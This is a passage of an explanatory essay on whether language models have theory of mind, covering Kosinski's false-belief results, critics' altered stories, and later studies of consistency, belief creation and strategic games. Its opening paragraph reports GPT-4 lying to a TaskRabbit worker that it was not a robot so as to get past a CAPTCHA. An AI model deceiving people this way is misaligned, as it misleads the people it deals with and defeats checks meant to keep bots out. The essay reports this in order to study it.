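A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) gives the example of GPT-4 trying to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When researchers prompted the model to reveal its reasoning, it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. The excerpt treats this as modelling another person's mind. Kosinski's practical point does not depend on that interpretation, because a lie can deceive the worker whatever process produced it.

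Over many different situations, though, the inner process matters in practice because it affects how a model behaves in untested cases. If a model tracks beliefs, it should predict that a label will not mislead someone who cannot read it. A model that has learned to repeat labels will get this wrong. Anyone who wants to use an LLM as a mediator therefore has reason to care which kind it is.

Turing's convention is safer when applied to people because they have similar brains and upbringings. Someone who passes a false-belief task can usually handle related situations as well. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that drawing conclusions about an ability from tests designed for humans requires assumptions about how human minds work, which may not hold for LLMs. The practical argument therefore needs evidence of humanlike behaviour across a wide range of situations,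 which 40 short stories cannot provide.

### What the paper claims and what Kosinski says in interviews

Kosinski asserts only that GPT-4 performs as well as six-year-olds on false-belief tasks, though the comparison can suggest other claims. Even this claim depends on comparing scores from two different scoring systems.

Functional equivalence would be a much broader claim. It means that a model does what the human ability does, judged by behaviour, whatever its internal workings. A functionally equivalent model would have to handle jokes, negotiations and lies as well as false-belief stories. Kosinski presents this as a forecast, writing that AI "might soon" be functionally indistinguishable from humans or differ only by being better at tracking mental states. GPT-4 had not reached that stage in every area. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* used a wider range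 of tests and found that the model matched or exceeded human performance on indirect requests and misdirection but struggled to detect faux pas.

Kosinski treats the further claim that LLMs and humans use the same inner process as only a possibility. He suggests that both may have developed "similar mechanisms", much as insects, birds and mammals evolved wings independently. The analogy better illustrates functional equivalence, because an insect's wing and a bird's wing both produce flight but have very different structures. His experiments compare only the models' answers, so they cannot show whether the processes behind them resemble human ones.

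Kosinski goes further in interviews. Two months after posting the preprint, he put his point about brains and networks to Gilson (2023) as a question, quoted in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*: "If a human brain can do it, why shouldn't a silicon brain do it?" That question still concerns what is possible, but in January 2025 he told PsyPost that human language reflects reasoning, personality and emotion, so an LLM "must model these processes" to predict the next word. He calls LLMs models of the human mind for this reason.

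The word "must" turns the paper's hypothesis into a necessity, but a predictor can succeed without modelling the causes of what it predicts. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles in their records without knowing about the orbits that produce them. A perfect predictor of everything people write might have to model their minds, but GPT-4 was not one, and it failed a quarter of Kosinski's tasks.

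In the same interview he described the ability to adopt others' perspectives as one of many "emergent abilities observed in modern AI systems". In the PNAS abstract he wrote only that a ToM-like ability "may have emerged". He replied to sceptics who object that LLMs merely recognise patterns by saying that the same is true of human intelligence. This is a fair answer to the word "merely", but it does not show that LLMs have learned the patterns needed to track beliefs. He also speculated that neural networks may develop abilities beyond consciousness, but false-belief tasks provide no evidence about this. Yet he left open whether to attribute ToM to LLMs, as he had in the paper.

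## What critics answer and what later tests show

Reviews now tend to cite Kosinski's paper together with Ullman's altered stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports the 40 tasks and the comparison with six-year-olds, then describes GPT-3.5's error on a story about a transparent bag. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses the same story as its first example of a failure in theory of mind. The pairing reflects three disagreements, over whether the controls rule out shortcuts, whether a system has to work the way a human mind does, and whether success on short stories carries over to other situations.

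### Do the controls rule out shortcuts?

In their July 2025 letter, Pang and colleagues drew on the study of animal minds when they asked researchers to rule out associative learning. Researchers in that field often follow Morgan's Canon, a rule that favours the simpler mental process whenever it can explain a behaviour. Pang and colleagues concede that the rule may lack justification, but note that even simple electronic circuits can learn by association.

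They also think it likely that developers trained or engineered newer models to solve ToM tasks. Their only evidence is the sudden jump in scores, which a general improvement in the models would explain equally well. The suspicion is still useful because it predicts that a model trained on false-belief tests will attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story resembles such a test, even if the container is transparent. Pang and colleagues also ask for tasks with "radically different patterns", because changing the names and objects in an old plot leaves the pattern intact.

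Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply. His hypothesis allows for models having seen similar stories in ordinary training text, but not for deliberate training on the test format, which could raise scores without theory of mind emerging as a by-product of language learning. His controls are evidence against simple drilling on that format, but GPT-4 usually failed the transparent-container story when Pi and colleagues tested the model on it.

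Newer models do better on that story. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new versions of most of Ullman's alterations and gave them to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In one story, a see-through shoe box holds children's toys but is labeled "nike shoes". GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude with reasoning switched on earned full marks on both prompts, while Claude with reasoning switched off earned half marks.

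The same models did badly when the transparent container appeared in a transfer story. Adu puts a flower in a clear bag of water, and while he is out, Lin moves it to an aquarium. The expected answer is that Adu will look in the aquarium, because he can see the flower as soon as he walks in. Claude, R1 and Grok-3-mini scored zero, and GPT-5 scored half marks. Every model also scored zero when the flower was in plain view on top of a chest and Lin moved it onto a suitcase. Claude's reasoning summary described that story as "a classic false belief task" and gave the stock answer, much as Pang and colleagues predicted.

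De Haan and colleagues instead blame the models' inability to picture the scene. The wording may also be at fault. The story ends by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and some people might well answer "the bag". The experiment can't separate these explanations because it used only one story for each alteration and had no human participants.

A larger set of results shows the same bias more clearly. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 on reworded transfer stories, some with false beliefs and some with true ones.

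| Model | False belief correct | True belief correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini became nearly perfect on false-belief tasks and much worse on true-belief controls, while its average score hardly changed. It attributed more false beliefs without getting better at telling when a character had one. A test without the controls would have shown a large improvement. By contrast, GPT-4o showed the opposite bias, and o1 improved on true beliefs with more reasoning.

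Over-attributing false beliefs is still poor evidence of deliberate training, because it also appears in a model that had only been trained to predict text. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on 192 versions of 12 transfer stories. One was OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so they could confirm that the data didn't contain these stories. They varied whether the character saw the move, and whether the last sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or "goes to get" it. After the first stage of training, the largest OLMo 2 model scored as follows.

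| Character's belief | "Thinks" | "Goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| False | 97.9% | 83.3% |
| True | 35.4% | 75.0% |

The word "thinks" made the model more likely to attribute a false belief to the character, whether or not the character had one. English usage may explain this, since a speaker who knows that something is true would normally say that a person "knows" it. People show the bias too, and its size in humans falls within the range that Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured across 41 open models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. The bias is unlikely to explain GPT-4's results on Kosinski's popcorn and cat stories, because the final belief prompts in those stories don't use "thinks" or "believes".

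The right-hand column of the table gives some support to Kosinski's hypothesis. This model was right well above half the time on both kinds of belief before any training to follow instructions or answer questions. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found that such success requires a large enough model and enough training text, and comes relatively late. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training text, but did no better than chance on false beliefs until it had processed 12.5%. Only 14 of the 41 smaller models that Trott and colleagues tested responded reliably to what the character knew, and the best reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people.

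Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training a model on text with the standard false-belief plots removed. If that model could tell true beliefs from false ones in unfamiliar plots, critics could no longer attribute its success to memorized tests or special training. If it failed and an otherwise identical model trained on the full text succeeded, Kosinski would have to give up the idea that ordinary language is enough.

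### Human behaviour or human computation?

Even a test that excluded every known shortcut would not satisfy everyone. Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers use "theory of mind" to mean two things: the fact that people attribute mental states to others, and the mental computation by which they do it. The positive and negative findings on LLMs can therefore both be correct. Most of the positive evidence concerns matching people's answers, while most of the negative evidence comes from altered stories, which researchers use to test whether a model reaches those answers as people do.

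They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and may touch the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but that would not show that it recognised itself, or that the test is useless for children. Ullman had made the same point in his reply to the preprint.

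Requiring a model to compute as humans do is a hard standard to apply because psychologists disagree about how humans do it. People may use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states more directly from what they observe. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also warn that altered stories can demand general reasoning as well as ToM, so a model's failure on one is hard to interpret.

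A model can also fail to match human behaviour by making fewer errors than people do. People who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed character will look there, an error called the curse of knowledge. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 showed no trace of this error and gave almost 100% probability to the location that fitted the character's belief. This is a failure if the model must strictly match people, but a success by Kosinski's standard, since he thinks AI might come to differ from humans only by tracking mental states better.

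In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model has any stable theory of mind, humanlike or not. Such a theory should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, work the same way in different settings, and allow the model to predict actions from mental states and infer mental states from actions.

The first test described a room in which a character named Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompts told GPT-4o what was in the containers, what Jason believed was in them and which fruit he liked, then asked which one he would open. Across 243 combinations of these details, GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a formula that used beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, although 85% of that formula's predictions were "box". A formula that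 always predicted the box fitted less well, so GPT-4o was doing more than picking the nearer container.

The researchers then set the same problem at a film festival. Action and romance films replaced the fruit, and screenings starting in 5 and 90 minutes replaced the near and far containers. If GPT-4o had one general theory, its answers in the first setting should have predicted its answers in the second almost perfectly. The table shows the correlations between the two sets of answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

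| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | .39 | .20 to .57 |

In a final experiment, Muchovej and colleagues took the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o inferred from an action and checked whether it would predict that same action from them. In both settings, it often did not. They conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

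The settings may be less equivalent than the design assumes. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is much more inconvenient than crossing a room, so a sensible observer could predict different choices. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately did not use people as the benchmark, so it is unclear how close to 1 a person's correlations would be. The failure to run the theory backwards is harder to excuse, because GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent even within a single setting. But the team tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in November of that year.

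*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* gives a simpler example of such a mismatch. Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the cashier. Models correctly answered that she was unaware of the mould but often predicted that she would report it.

Such inconsistency matters even to someone who, like Kosinski, cares only about behaviour. If a current model were as consistent as human participants across such settings, it would meet most of Muchovej and colleagues' demands. It would still not satisfy a critic who requires a model to compute as humans do, because that critic would accept only evidence about the model's internal processing.

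Kouwenhoven and colleagues provide a little evidence of that kind. They isolated the difference that the word "thinks" makes to the internal activity of a mid-sized OLMo 2 model. Adding this difference to the model's activity on prompts without the word led it to attribute more false beliefs, and subtracting it led to fewer. Part of the model's performance therefore depends on its response to one verb, though it may also track what the character saw.

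### Beyond short false-belief stories

Strachan and colleagues had already shown in 2024, using a wider range of tests, that GPT-4's success was uneven. Later studies have tested more complicated reasoning and, more recently, whether models can act on it.

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning about nested mental states, such as what one person wants another to believe about a third. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. The mental-state statements ranged from order two, the level of Kosinski's tasks, to order six. 29,259 people in the UK each judged one statement.

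GPT-4 got 89% of the mental-state statements right, and the human sample got 90%. The abstract highlights order six, where GPT-4 scored 93% and humans 82%, but that gap was six answers out of 56 and was not statistically significant. Humans were significantly better at order five, with 98% to GPT-4's 82%. Street and colleagues counted the human answer to a statement as correct when most of the people who saw it were right, so GPT-4 was compared with a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual.

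The models in this study are old, since the researchers queried them two to three years before its publication in January 2026. Newer models get nearly perfect scores on tests of this type. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports perfect scores for leading models on questions about one character's belief about another's false belief. De Haan and colleagues found that GPT-5 made only one partial mistake on a battery that included lies, sarcasm, double bluffs and nested beliefs.

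Longer conversations were harder, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025. In the FANToM benchmark, some characters miss part of a conversation, and a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question about who knows what. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores of 44.4% for o1-preview, 11.1% for GPT-4o and at most 1.9% for o3-mini.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The model had to create a belief, rather than predict one, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Liam believe wrongly that a clock is in the cupboard, it could let him see the clock there, send him away and then move it. Each of the 600 tasks also had a question-and-answer version. The table gives success rates, calculated from the study's counts, for the 440 tasks that involved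 false beliefs.

| Model | Answering questions | Creating the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Four models answered the questions about equally well, but GPT-5 did far better than the others when they had to act. GPT-5 also created the required beliefs in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed. A score on a question-and-answer test like Kosinski's is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do with beliefs in practice, and can overstate or understate that ability.

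GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, whom Slater and colleagues had screened with two easy tasks. People's success rate varied less across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point compared with nearly five for GPT-5. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on verbal associations than people do, and they do not rule out shortcuts. The characters in the test also do whatever they are told, which makes them easier to manage than real people.

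Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested models and people in a competitive game. Each played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that predicted how the player would react to its moves. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned significantly less, but all three improved when the prompt made them predict the employer's move before choosing.

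That improvement is weaker evidence of mind-reading than it appears. DeepSeek's average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 points although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4 although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched moves more often also tended to earn more, so more frequent switching may explain part of the gain. A second game, a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, provides better evidence, because GPT-5 did better than the human players and adjusted to three opponents that reasoned to different depths.

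The newest models in these two studies of action date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them. The results already make it hard to maintain that LLMs can only complete familiar stories. Sceptics would have more reason to change their minds if newer models performed as consistently as people across settings and could manage people who have their own aims and don't follow instructions. Kosinski's forecast of functional equivalence would look less likely if models kept improving on tests like these but still failed simple variations that most people get right.
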